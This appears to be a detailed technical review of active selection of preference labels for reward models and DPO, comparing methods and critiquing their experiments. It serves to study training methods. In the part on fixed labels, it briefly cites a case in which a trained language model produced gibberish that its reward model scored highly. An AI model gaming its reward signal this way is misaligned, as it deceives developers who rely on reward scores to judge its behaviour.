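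- In a language task, the questions compared Reddit comments about veterinary problems, and the learned reward had to judge comments about philosophy. The hidden reward was a random weighting of features such as readability, sentiment and relevance.

The new rule beat information gain on all three, by up to 85%. Ellis and colleagues did not report a comparison with random choice, so the result does not show how many labels the rule would save a developer who currently chooses at random.

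It also does not show how much of the advantage comes from ignoring equivalent parameters. One of the similarity measures, called ρ-projection, compares reward functions by converting their rewards for a fixed list of outputs into probabilities. For two outputs whose rewards differ by 1 or 3, the probabilities are (0.73, 0.27) or (0.95, 0.05), so the measure treats two functions with identical rankings as different. Unlike information gain, every version of the new rule had a description of the outputs on which the reward would be used. This probably explains most of the advantage, since BAIT also lost its advantage without its target. In the language task, matching the rule to the measure of success did not always help. A version based on predicting the winner of each comparison eventually did better on the ρ-projection measure than the version designed for that measure.

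### Information gain with neural reward models

Keeping a sample of plausible reward functions is easy with 15 weights and hard with thousands. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, extend information gain to small neural networks with a method called PreferenceEKF:

1. Train the network on eight labelled pairs and save 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way.
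2. Find the 200 main directions in which the parameters moved, and allow later changes only along these directions.
3. Represent the belief as a normal distribution over the position along each direction.
4. Draw 100 networks from this distribution, use them to compute the information gain of the candidate pairs, and request a label for the best one.
5. Update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which treats the predicted probability as a straight-line function of the parameters. Return to step 4.

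The update uses only the newest label, so the network does not need retraining. It resembles the influence estimate with the new label's curvature included, except that it uses a noise variance of 0.07 for every label instead of pq. A surprising label on a very confident prediction therefore moves the network less than it would with pq.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories from simulated walking robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. They did 12 runs per task, each with 60 pairs chosen from a pool of 150,000. The simulated labeller followed the Bradley–Terry model, and roughly 5% to 15% of its answers favoured the trajectory with the lower hidden reward. They scored the reward model by the average log-probability it gave to the preferences in 3,000 test pairs. A model that gave every preference a 50% probability would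 score −0.69. They then computed the normalized area under the curve of this score against the number of labels.

The experiments compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty, and tested each with both information gain and random choice. A Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained parameters using the curvature of the loss. Last-layer sampling draws many plausible settings of the final layer only.

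| Method | Information gain minus random choice | p-value | Lead of PreferenceEKF, both using information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | +0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the five methods. It helped the ensemble most, but PreferenceEKF with random pairs beat the ensemble with actively selected pairs by about 0.04. The two methods that learned best, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling, gained only 0.01 and 0.03 from active selection. On these tasks, a developer would have gained more from improving how the reward model learns from labels than from improving how pairs are selected.

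Besides information gain, Zhou and Biyik tried entropy, which is uncertainty sampling, and the variance of the predictions. With either of these two rules, active selection did not beat random choice for either PreferenceEKF or last-layer sampling. Across all five methods, information gain did best, variance came second and entropy third. This is the clearest evidence from simulation that a change-based rule can beat uncertainty sampling when both use the same reward model and pool. Information gain also took little extra computation for PreferenceEKF, where a run took 12.1 minutes, compared with 9.9 minutes for random choice.

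The better reward models did not produce better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik used each learned reward to train a policy on the recorded trajectories, the policies performed about equally well, and most came close to policies trained on the hidden reward itself. The test may not have been sensitive enough to reveal a difference, because a policy trained on recordings of expert behaviour can succeed by imitating the expert and largely ignoring the reward.

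### Replacing the simulated labeller with people

Zhou and Biyik then repeated the comparison with crowd-sourced human preferences, using five repetitions per task. None of the five methods did better with actively chosen pairs than with random ones, and none learned to predict the preferences well.

With five repetitions instead of 12, the error margins are about one and a half times as wide. Margins that wide could hide a gain of 0.01, but not the ensemble's gain of 0.12. So all of the advantage measurable in the simulation disappeared when people supplied the labels.

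Noise alone is a poor explanation, since the simulated labels already contained mistakes. But those mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry formula, as the reward model assumes, and all the answers came from a single hidden reward function. The other simulated labellers also made errors, but they answered from one fixed target through a response formula that the learner knew. Information gain can subtract only the randomness that this formula predicts.

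The crowd-sourced labels came from many people, and Zhou and Biyik suggest that the failure arose because these people wanted different things. The second pair in the table shows how this could happen. If half the labellers judge by the first reward function and half by the second, either answer is equally likely, but the pair's expected information gain is calculated as 0.71 bits. One answer raises the probability of the first function from 50% to 95%. An opposite answer from the next labeller takes it back to 50%, and the pair returns to the top of the ranking. The learner has used two labels on a question that the two groups answer differently, while random choice would have used more of its labels on pairs where they agree.

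The experiment does not isolate this cause. People may also have judged the trajectories by qualities that the reward model could not represent. And when no method can learn much from the labels, choosing them better makes little difference.

Bıyık and colleagues' study with people makes inconsistency between labellers a more plausible explanation. Each learned reward came from one person's answers, and each participant first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Information gain still outperformed volume removal, although the study did not test random choice. A developer whose labels all come from one expert with settled criteria is closer to the simulations than one who pools labels from a crowd, or from several experts who disagree.

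## Results from language reward models trained on recorded preferences

Zhou and Biyik found no method for which active choice beat random choice when people supplied the labels, but those people were judging the movements of simulated robots. A reward model for text starts from a pretrained language model, so it may learn more from each label and gain less from careful selection. Several groups have tested active selection on language data, mostly without collecting new human labels.

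### How the experiments work

Label-reveal experiments on preferences use a large dataset of recorded human comparisons. At intervals, the researcher tests the reward model on comparisons withheld from the selection rule to produce a learning curve for each rule.

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the output the labeller preferred. Some papers instead use the average log-likelihood, which also accounts for the model's confidence.

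The gap between two learning curves can be expressed as extra accuracy or as labels saved, and the saving usually sounds more impressive. Suppose accuracy rises by one point each time the number of labels doubles. A rule that needs a third fewer labels than random choice to reach the same accuracy is then only 0.6 points more accurate with the same number of labels.

Noise in the held-out labels shrinks the measured gain further. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard, each labeller would give the majority answer 84% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of the recorded labels. Correcting a wrong prediction would raise the model's expected accuracy on that pair from 16% to 84%, a gain of 68 points instead of 100, so a true improvement of three points would be measured as about two.

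### An early disappointment

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) knew of no earlier attempt to actively choose human feedback for a fine-tuned language model. They estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work. If fewer labels were enough, labellers could also take more care over each one. An earlier project they describe collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article, apparently because hurried labellers preferred copies.

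The dataset contained human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts, 92,858 of them for training, and the main reward model had 417 million parameters. At each step, the program drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the pair that the selection rule scored highest, up to 4,096 labels in total. The experiments compared random choice with uncertainty sampling and two rules based on an ensemble of reward models. The variance rule picks the pair on which the ensemble's predictions differ most. Thompson sampling picks a member of the ensemble at random and follows that member's highest predicted reward.

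None of the three methods was significantly more accurate than random choice, either on Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles. The same was true with a smaller budget of 1,024 labels. This was surprising because, in an earlier study, a method much like the variance rule had reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the simulated control tasks and video games.

Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because the randomness in people's answers varied greatly from pair to pair, and the rule favoured the most random pairs. The variance rule should avoid those pairs, so they looked for another explanation for its failure. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble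 was most wrong. In the best case, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 with 42 members, compared with 0.25 with three.

The paper suggests that the ensemble members were too similar after fine-tuning because each began as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random final layer. Training several language models from scratch would give more variety, but few developers would accept the expense just to choose labels.

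A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but it would still help the variance rule find pairs with larger errors. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. At this correlation, the pair that the rule picks out of 16 would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The rule may well have found pairs on which the model was unusually wrong, without their labels measurably improving its predictions on other pairs.

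The experiment could also have missed a modest gain. Trained on the full dataset, the same model reached only 61.8% accuracy on the Reddit test pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3 points over five training runs. If runs on 4,096 labels vary as much, two selection rules with five runs each must differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. That is a large difference to expect from a selection rule, since training on all 92,858 labels improves accuracy by only about 12 points over guessing. Detecting a one-point gain reliably would take around 90 runs of each rule.

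### Uncertain pairs that repeat one another

Better uncertainty estimates would not help much if the most uncertain pairs all resembled one another. A more recent paper, which introduced a Bayesian rule for preference learning, found that choosing pairs by model uncertainty alone leads to this redundancy.

The score therefore has two parts. The first measures uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. The second measures how widely the chosen prompts are spread in a language model's internal feature space, so a pair scores higher if its prompt is unlike those already chosen. This second part needs no labels and doesn't depend on the reward model's predictions, which makes it useful in early rounds, when those predictions are poor.

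In its developers' experiments, the rule needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random choice on two datasets of human preferences. It also did better than earlier Bayesian rules, so spreading out the prompts evidently helped. The 33% reduction was on Reddit summaries, the same kind of data on which Gleave and Irving found none.

The two results are compatible. The newer experiment continued to more than 20,000 labels and measured log-likelihood, which can improve while accuracy stays the same. If accuracy rises by one point each time the number of labels doubles, a method that needs a third fewer labels would raise accuracy by only about half a point at the same number of labels, which is far too small a difference to detect with Gleave and Irving's five runs.

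### D-optimal design on the last layer

D-optimal design combines uncertainty with variety in a single formula. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the published version of *Reviving The Classics*, contains the broadest comparison of it with other rules. The comparison covers eight methods, three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and two datasets, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's preference data.

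Shen and colleagues used 40,000 training prompts with ten answers each, and labeled the pairs with an existing reward model, which they call the golden reward model, instead of human judges. This made it practical to label any pair that a rule might choose, including pairs that no human dataset contains. But the experiment measures how quickly a small reward model learns to imitate another reward model, which has one fixed set of standards.

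Two measures were used to evaluate the learned reward model on 2,000 test prompts with 500 answers each. The first is the rank correlation between the learned and golden scores of the answers to the same prompt. The second, best-of-N, is the golden model's score for the answer that the learned model scores highest among the 500. Giving a very high score to even one bad answer lowers a reward model's best-of-N result but hardly affects its average accuracy.

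The rules differ in how much of the Fisher information they use, so the comparison helps show which parts matter. Of each pair's contribution, pq·g gᵀ, entropy uses only p. Another rule maximizes the determinant of the sum of g gᵀ and ignores p. D-optimal design uses both factors, and a past-aware version also includes the information from all earlier batches. The other rules tested were:

- the largest predicted gap
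- a coreset method, which looks for a small set of pairs that would train nearly the same model as the whole pool
- BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a batch as a whole.

Both versions of D-optimal design did better than the other methods across language models, datasets and batch sizes. Their results also varied much less over the five repetitions than those of the alternatives, which sometimes trained unstably. Shen and colleagues rank the learning curves but don't report how many labels D-optimal design saves relative to entropy or random choice, so a developer cannot use the result in a cost calculation.

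Combining p with the features worked better than using either alone. In a small simulation with two-dimensional data, the entropy rule mostly paired points with nearly equal rewards, and the largest-gap rule paired extreme points with many others. D-optimal design chose varied points and often compared several of them with the same anchor, which ties their scores to a common reference.

The plain version did well compared with the past-aware one, even though it starts every round as though no labels existed. The shortcut that makes choosing a batch tractable may explain why. It gives each pair the score pq·gᵀM⁻¹g, where M already includes all 20,000 candidates. If the developer has 5,000 labels on similar pairs, adding their information multiplies M by about 1.25, which divides every score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Past labels make a difference only where they cover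 directions that the current pool doesn't, or where the pool covers directions that they don't.

With 64 units in the last hidden layer, M has only 4,096 entries. Shen and colleagues suggest that the method is fast enough to choose pairs while a user waits. Doubling the number of hidden units, or the number of prompts drawn in each round, made little difference.

In tests with batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels, D-optimal design improved as the batches got smaller, while the other methods showed no clear trend. The predicted preference probability p and the features both come from the latest reward model, so a rule that relies on both can benefit more from frequent retraining.

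Shen and colleagues conjecture that D-optimal design, a method built for linear models, works on a neural network because the embeddings of a pretrained language model are already close to linear features for reward. They also suggest that fitting the lower layers first and treating only the last layer as uncertain makes D-optimal design more robust than BatchBALD, which has to represent uncertainty about the whole network. They don't test either explanation in a separate experiment.

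The advantage of D-optimal design looks less reliable with human labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* used people's recorded choices from Anthropic's dataset. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling caught up. The studies also differ in their features, batch sizes and measures of success, so the source of the labels is only one possible reason for the different results.

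### Comparing answers to different prompts

Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with comparisons between answers to different prompts. Learning was faster in most cases. Selection by entropy improved the most, but D-optimal design still performed best.

Entropy sampling probably gained so much because it handles near-duplicates poorly. Two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal scores often have nearly the same content, while answers to different prompts can have equal scores and still differ in almost every feature. Changing the pool therefore gave entropy sampling some of the benefit that D-optimal design gets from computing g.

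With ten answers to each of 500 prompts, a random sample of 20,000 pairs of answers contains only about 36 pairs that answer the same prompt, so nearly every label in this version compared answers to different prompts.

A golden reward model can compare the scores of any two answers, even to different prompts, but a person might be baffled if asked whether a clear explanation of a tax rule is better than a slightly vague recipe for soup. Shen and colleagues argue that comparisons across prompts make sense if people judge by a single underlying reward, and that answers to two prompts that differ by one unimportant word should be comparable. They concede that the reward might vary too sharply between prompts for this to work in general. A developer could start with closely related prompts and check whether experts agree on these comparisons as often as they do when comparing answers to the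 same prompt.

DPO in its usual form cannot use these labels either, because Z(x) cancels only when both answers belong to the same prompt.

### Labels for single reasoning steps

Choosing labels by uncertainty alone has worked better in mathematics. A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of scoring the whole answer, and its labels take a lot of work because someone has to check every step. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ActPRM, which requests labels only for solutions the reward model is unsure about.

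It works as follows:

1. Build a reward model with many small output layers, or heads, on top of one shared language model.
2. For each solution in a new batch, compute every head's probability that each step is correct.
3. Request labels for the solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is less than 95% confident or the heads' predictions have a standard deviation above 0.005.
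4. Train on the labelled solutions and skip the rest.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, provided the labels. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached an average F1 of 0.673 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. This matched training on the whole pool while using half the labels, and it was 3.3% better than random selection with the same number of labels. After processing the whole pool, ActPRM had requested labels for 62.5% of the solutions and its F1 had risen to 0.680.

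Duan and colleagues found that combining low confidence and disagreement worked better than using either alone. Adding more heads also helped, up to about 32. The disagreement threshold was only half a percentage point, which fits Gleave and Irving's observation that models which share a pretrained starting point disagree very little. Here, though, even slight disagreement was informative. Duan and colleagues encourage variety among the heads by penalizing each one for moving away from its own random starting values.

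The kind of label is the easiest explanation for the difference from the summaries. People can reasonably disagree about which of two summaries is better, but a step in a calculation is usually either right or wrong. A prediction near one half for a step is therefore more likely to mean that the model lacks knowledge that a label can supply. If a developer buys judgments of factual correctness, those labels are more like the calculation labels than judgments of style would be.

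Skipping confident predictions also loses little training signal when they are correct, because their gradients are small. But like expected gradient length, the method can miss confident errors. If all the heads confidently accept a wrong step and no other step in the solution looks doubtful, nobody checks that step.

The comparison with random choice has some weaknesses. Duan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of the two thresholds and highlighted the best, though most of the others also beat random choice. Their random baseline is taken from intermediate points in a single training run over the full pool. If the training schedule was set for the whole run, the model halfway through may be worse than one trained to completion on half the data.

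A second experiment applied the method to more than a million unlabelled solutions and kept about 60% for labelling. The resulting model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, slightly higher than two earlier models of the same size, at 20% and 6% of their annotation costs. Selection can explain only part of these savings, because keeping 60% of the data cuts the cost by 40%, not by 80% or 94%. The rest must come from other differences, such as a cheaper way of producing each label.

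### The missing test of expected model change

None of these experiments includes expected gradient length or expected error reduction, and we know of no direct test of either on a language reward model. Gleave and Irving mention expected model change among the known strategies but didn't try it. Lin and colleagues use gradients to choose preference pairs, but they train the language model directly with DPO, so there is no separate reward model to test.

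The closest substitute for expected gradient length is the shortcut that Shen and colleagues use for D-optimal design. Its score is the expected squared gradient length, corrected by M⁻¹. It did better than entropy, so the size of the gradient can add useful information beyond p, but this result doesn't show that the uncorrected length works.

A direct test would be easy to run because Shen and colleagues have released their code and embeddings. Expected gradient length for the last layer, 2pq‖g‖, can be calculated from values that their program already computes. Expected error reduction would take more work, but the language model stays frozen, so even several versions of the small reward network would run quickly on stored embeddings.

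Gleave and Irving propose a related experiment that would greedily select the labels that most improve accuracy on held-out pairs, looking at the true labels while choosing. No real selection rule could do this, but it would give a rough idea of how much any rule could gain. If even this search barely beat random choice, the pairs would be about equally informative, and computing gradients to tell them apart would be pointless.

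### Old answers and fixed labels

A recorded dataset often contains only two answers per prompt, so a selection rule can choose only one pair for each prompt. Gleave and Irving warn that their experiment may understate the value of active learning as a result, since newly written summaries could form more informative pairs than the recorded ones.

Old answers can also make a rule look better than it is. The held-out pairs usually come from the same language models as the pool, so a rule scores well if it selects labels that help the reward model recognize those models' mistakes. Newer language models make different mistakes. A rule that uses its labels on old ones, such as broken grammar, could have an excellent learning curve but be of little use for judging fluent answers with subtle factual errors.

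A developer who distrusts a label can ask a second expert, but a program that replays a recorded dataset gets the same answer every time. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds reuses the same labelling mistakes, so the error bars leave out the variation that a new group of labellers would bring. This matters most for rules that select near-ties, where a different labeller would often have chosen the other answer.

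Held-out accuracy may also be the wrong thing to improve. It gives every recorded pair equal weight, while reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring outputs, even if they are unlike any in the recorded pairs. Gleave and Irving point to earlier work in which a language model trained this way produced gibberish that its reward model scored highly. If no held-out pair contains such gibberish, a reward model can overrate it without losing accuracy. Best-of-500 selection is a tougher test because it can expose errors among the highest-scoring answers, but all 500 answers still come from a language model that has never been trained to raise its reward model score.

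## Results when the selected labels train the language model itself

Zhou and Biyik found on their robot tasks that a more accurate reward model does not always lead to better behaviour. Several groups have therefore skipped the separate reward model and used the selected labels to train a language model with DPO, then judged its answers. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

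### Sharpe-ratio selection

Belakaria and colleagues tested SHARP on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. SHARP scores a pair by dividing the average length of its two possible gradients by the standard deviation of that length. At each step, they scored 384 random pairs, revealed the labels of the 64 highest-scoring pairs and made one DPO update. After 448 steps, a model had trained on 28,672 labels, less than 18% of those available.

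People labelled both datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a collection of comparisons between Reddit comments. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the answers people had preferred in the dataset. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because language model judges tend to favour one position.

Both versions of the rule did better than ordinary DPO without selection, by up to 5% in win rate. That was the largest of 84 differences, measured every 4,096 labels across three models, two datasets and both versions, so the typical gain was smaller.

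As explained earlier, ‖g‖ cancels out of SHARP's score, which is 1/|p − q| if both labels are treated as equally likely. Weighting the labels by p and q instead gives an average length of 2pq‖g‖ and a standard deviation of √(pq)·|p − q|·‖g‖, so the score becomes 2√(pq)/|p − q|. The unweighted and weighted scores are 5 and 4.9 for p = 0.6, and 1.25 and 0.75 for p = 0.9. Since 4pq = 1 − (p − q)², the square of the weighted score equals the square of the unweighted score minus one. Both versions therefore rank every pool in the same order as uncertainty sampling.

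Belakaria and colleagues found that the versions performed about equally well and suggested that a prior belief about the label might be unnecessary. A simpler explanation is that the versions choose the same pairs when given the same model and candidates, so any difference between their learning curves is chance. The experiment didn't include uncertainty sampling as a baseline, but in effect it compared uncertainty sampling with random choice, and uncertainty sampling performed better. The experiment provides no evidence about whether gradient length helps.

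### ActiveDPO

ActiveDPO keeps the gradients in its score. Lin and colleagues compute the gap gradient g in the language model under training and choose the pair with the largest

√(gᵀV⁻¹g)

where V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs chosen so far, plus a small constant in every direction. The rule resembles that of Das and colleagues, with the language model's own gradients in place of fixed features. The program adds each chosen pair to V before it looks for the next, so near-duplicates can't fill a batch.

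Lin and colleagues justify the score with a bound on the error of the reward gap. If d is the gap the model predicts and d* is the true gap, then with high probability, for all pairs at once,

|d − d*| ≤ ν·√(gᵀV⁻¹g) + ε

The factor ν is the same for every pair, so the highest-scoring pair is the one whose gap could be most wrong.

The proof covers a fully connected network with layers so wide that training hardly changes its gradients. Such a network behaves like a linear model with g as its features, and ε accounts for the small changes that remain. This term grows with the number of rounds. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the width, so halving it takes layers 64 times as wide. Language models are transformers, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two results they need for that architecture is still unproven.

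The experiments also depart from the theorem by leaving out a penalty that it adds to the training objective and by scaling all gradients to length 1 to remove the effect of answer length. The bound is a reason to try the rule, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the version that Lin and colleagues ran.

The factor pq appears in neither the score nor V. This matters little if all rewards lie between −1 and 1, as the theorem assumes. The true gap is then at most 2, so pq lies between 0.105 and 0.25, and omitting it makes the estimate of a label's information wrong by a factor of at most 2.4. But DPO training doesn't keep a language model's gaps below 2. A label on a pair with a gap of 5 carries one thirty-eighth as much information as a label on a tied pair, yet ActiveDPO scores the two pairs alike if their gradients are alike. Omitting pq does help guard against confident mistakes, as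 it does in Das and colleagues' rule.

#### What the experiments found

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, and the selection rule chose 50 pairs to label. The new answers had no human labels, so a public reward model trained on people's earlier preferences labeled the pairs. The same reward model then scored the trained language model's answers to 100 prompts.

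By that measure, ActiveDPO did better than random choice, Das and colleagues' rule and a rule that favours large reward gaps. In one test, its lead had disappeared by the last round, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the size of the language model. When they measured win rates against the initial model, ActiveDPO also generally led in the last few rounds. They present the results as learning curves and don't say how many labels ActiveDPO saves.

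The comparison with Das and colleagues' rule is not quite fair. Lin and colleagues ran that rule in its original form, which doesn't generate new answers as the model improves, so part of ActiveDPO's lead may come from using newer answers. They did not test uncertainty sampling or plain expected gradient length, 2pq‖g‖.

In another test, scaling the gradients to length 1 consistently improved the results with Gemma on the question-answering data but made little difference on the summaries. Since scaling discards the size of the change that a label would cause, the benefit of the gradients probably comes from their directions. Compressing the gradients to fewer than 8,192 numbers made the results worse, and keeping more than that did not improve them.

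Lin and colleagues also argue that the selection rule should use the model being trained, because different models need different labels. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained each resulting model separately on three sets of preference pairs. One set gave the best win rate for one model and the worst for the other. This is good evidence that the most useful data depend on the model. It doesn't show that gradients can identify those data, because Lin and colleagues formed the sets by clustering texts by content.

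Each round requires computing gradients for 3,000 answers, or 60 per label collected, and recomputing gradients for all the pairs chosen earlier. At the speed Min and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model, the 3,000 gradients would take about ten minutes, or 12 seconds per label, which may be less time than an expert takes to read the two answers.

### Choosing pairs the model already ranks confidently

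The large-gap rule in Lin and colleagues' comparison comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). It needs no gradients and works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current language model.
2. Estimate the entropy of the model's answers from their average negative log-probability, and keep the prompts where it is highest.
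3. Among those prompts, choose the pairs with the largest reward gap |d| under the model's own implicit reward.

The rule therefore selects prompts for which the model has high uncertainty about what to write. In step 3, it selects the pairs where the model most confidently predicts which answer is better, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well with Gemma. With Llama 2, it started well but fell behind later and did worse than random choice. Lin and colleagues suggest that labels on large-gap pairs help at first because an inaccurate model ranks some of these pairs the wrong way round, and the labels correct it. Once the model has improved, it ranks most large-gap pairs correctly and learns little from their labels.

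*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares this rule with random choice much more broadly. The researchers trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds. In each setting, the same reward model or GPT-5 model supplied the labels and judged the trained model's answers against the starting model's.

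The published averages allow 27 comparisons between the two methods. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of them:

| Labeller and judge | Comparisons | Random choice higher |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 7 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 4 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 models of three sizes | 6 | 6 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. But with GPT-5 as labeller and judge, Qwen2.5-7B reached a win rate of 54.7% after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on the rule's pairs, so the labels the rule chose did not improve the model.

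The researchers also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the models. For Gemma-2B on the harmlessness prompts, random choice lowered average accuracy by 9.6 percentage points with Beaver as labeller and 12.4 points with DeBERTa, while Muldrew and colleagues' rule left it almost unchanged. The large average losses came from individual runs that collapsed. They suggest that active selection may make training more stable when it is this fragile. But for Llama-3.2-3B on the general instructions, with DeBERTa as labeller, accuracy fell by 9.4 points under the rule and rose by 1.1 under random choice. With only three runs per method, chance could easily determine which method has a run that collapses.

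Active selection took about 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The researchers consider this twentyfold increase in time hard to justify, and in their experiments it was, because their labels came from models and cost almost nothing. For a developer who pays experts, three extra minutes per cycle on one GPU is a minor expense, and the poor win rates are the stronger objection to active selection.

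*Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes the result to what language models have already learned in pretraining. Another possible explanation is the choice of rule, since a rule that picks confidently ranked pairs will often request labels the model could have predicted. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one active rule. Their experiment provides little evidence about rules based on gradients or rules that choose pairs with small gaps.

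### Pairing a strong answer with a weak one

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that choosing pairs with large reward gaps can work very well. Thirty language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answer about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small reward networks predicts each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. For each prompt, a selection rule picks one of the 435 possible pairs, and the language model Qwen3-235B labels it. The ensemble trains on the new labels after every 64 prompts. Unlike the rules above, these rules never skip a prompt and decide only which two answers to compare.

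The researchers tested each rule's labels in two ways. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on them with DPO and measured its average score on four benchmarks for mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. They also trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the first test and 0.290 on the second.

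| Rule | Answers it pairs | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Any two | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The two whose preference probability is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | Two that may each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
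| DeltaQwen | Always those of Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, with no labeller | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The paper introduces DRTS and DeltaUCB, which both select pairs with large gaps. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 labels chosen by these methods than with 60,000 labels on random pairs. The claim that one sixth of the labels is enough is based on this result. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark of general answer quality. Without it, DRTS still gained 0.083 on average, compared with 0.036 for random choice.

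The language model's advantage persisted when the researchers repeated the selection and training with five random seeds. DRTS gained an average of 0.114 and DeltaUCB 0.101. For the reward model, the averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single result of 0.278 for random choice. The higher figures in the table are therefore poor evidence that large gaps help a reward model.

The quality of the selected answers helps explain why InfoMax and DTS did badly at choosing labels to train the language model. Qwen3-235B scored the answers from 1 to 5. InfoMax often chose answers from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict, and its preferred answers averaged only 3.7. A language model trained on such pairs learns to favour mediocre answers over slightly worse ones. DTS paired answers that averaged 4.9 and 4.6, which left little difference to learn from, whereas DRTS paired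 answers that averaged 4.8 and 2.0.

DeltaQwen's result makes it harder to use this study to justify buying labels. DeltaQwen assumes that the larger model's answer is better, without consulting an annotator, and it produced the best language model in the table. For general-purpose prompts, training on the contrast between a strong model and a weak one was evidently enough. But DeltaQwen's labels produced by far the worst reward model. It also did much worse when IPO or SimPO replaced DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules. Random choice also did well with IPO and SimPO, but only with a large number of labels.

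The five-sixths reduction applies only to labels. The system still generates 30 answers for every prompt it uses, which the researchers acknowledge takes a lot of computation. The ensemble was also built on a reward model that other developers had already trained on preference data, so its predicted gaps were probably reliable from the first round. A developer who needs expert labels because no good reward model exists for the field wouldn't have that advantage.

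### Preference variance

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to whole prompts. A prompt's preference variance is the variance of p over pairs of the language model's answers to it. Their low-variance example is "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets nearly the same answer every time. Their high-variance example is "How to hack a computer?", which can produce anything from a polite refusal to detailed instructions. They estimate the variance before training by taking p from a fixed reward model.

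Swapping the two answers in a pair turns p into 1 − p, so the average of p is always one half. The variance is therefore the average of

(p − ½)² = ¼ − pq

and a prompt has a high preference variance when its pairs have a low average pq. If every pair is a tie, the variance is zero. If every pair has a p of 0.9 or 0.1, it is 0.16. Ranking prompts by preference variance gives exactly the reverse of the order produced by averaging the uncertainty score 2pq over each prompt's pairs.

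Guo and colleagues nevertheless connect high variance with large gradients. Their theorem states that, for any prompt,

length of the DPO gradient ≤ C × (preference variance)^(1/3)

where C depends on β, the length of the answers and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. In this theorem, p comes from the language model under training instead of the fixed reward model.

DPO normally starts with the language model equal to the reference model, so every p is one half and the preference variance is zero. A label on a tied pair still produces a gradient of length ½‖g‖, but the theorem, taken literally, would make the first gradient zero, and training could never begin. The bound can therefore only hold for an average in which the gradients of opposite labels cancel, so it doesn't limit what the model can learn from labels that consistently favour the better answer. A second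 theorem uses the variance estimated from the fixed reward model, but it adds error terms that grow with the disagreement between that model and the language model's implicit reward. At the start of training, the implicit reward of every answer is zero, so the disagreement is as large as the rewards themselves.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Training on prompts with high preference variance gave better results than training on random or low-variance prompts. In one test with the UltraFeedback dataset, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance produced a better language model than training on the whole dataset. Reward models with only 1 billion or 3 billion parameters were good enough to select the prompts. Guo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's original labels as human, but a language model produced them.

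### Two kinds of gap

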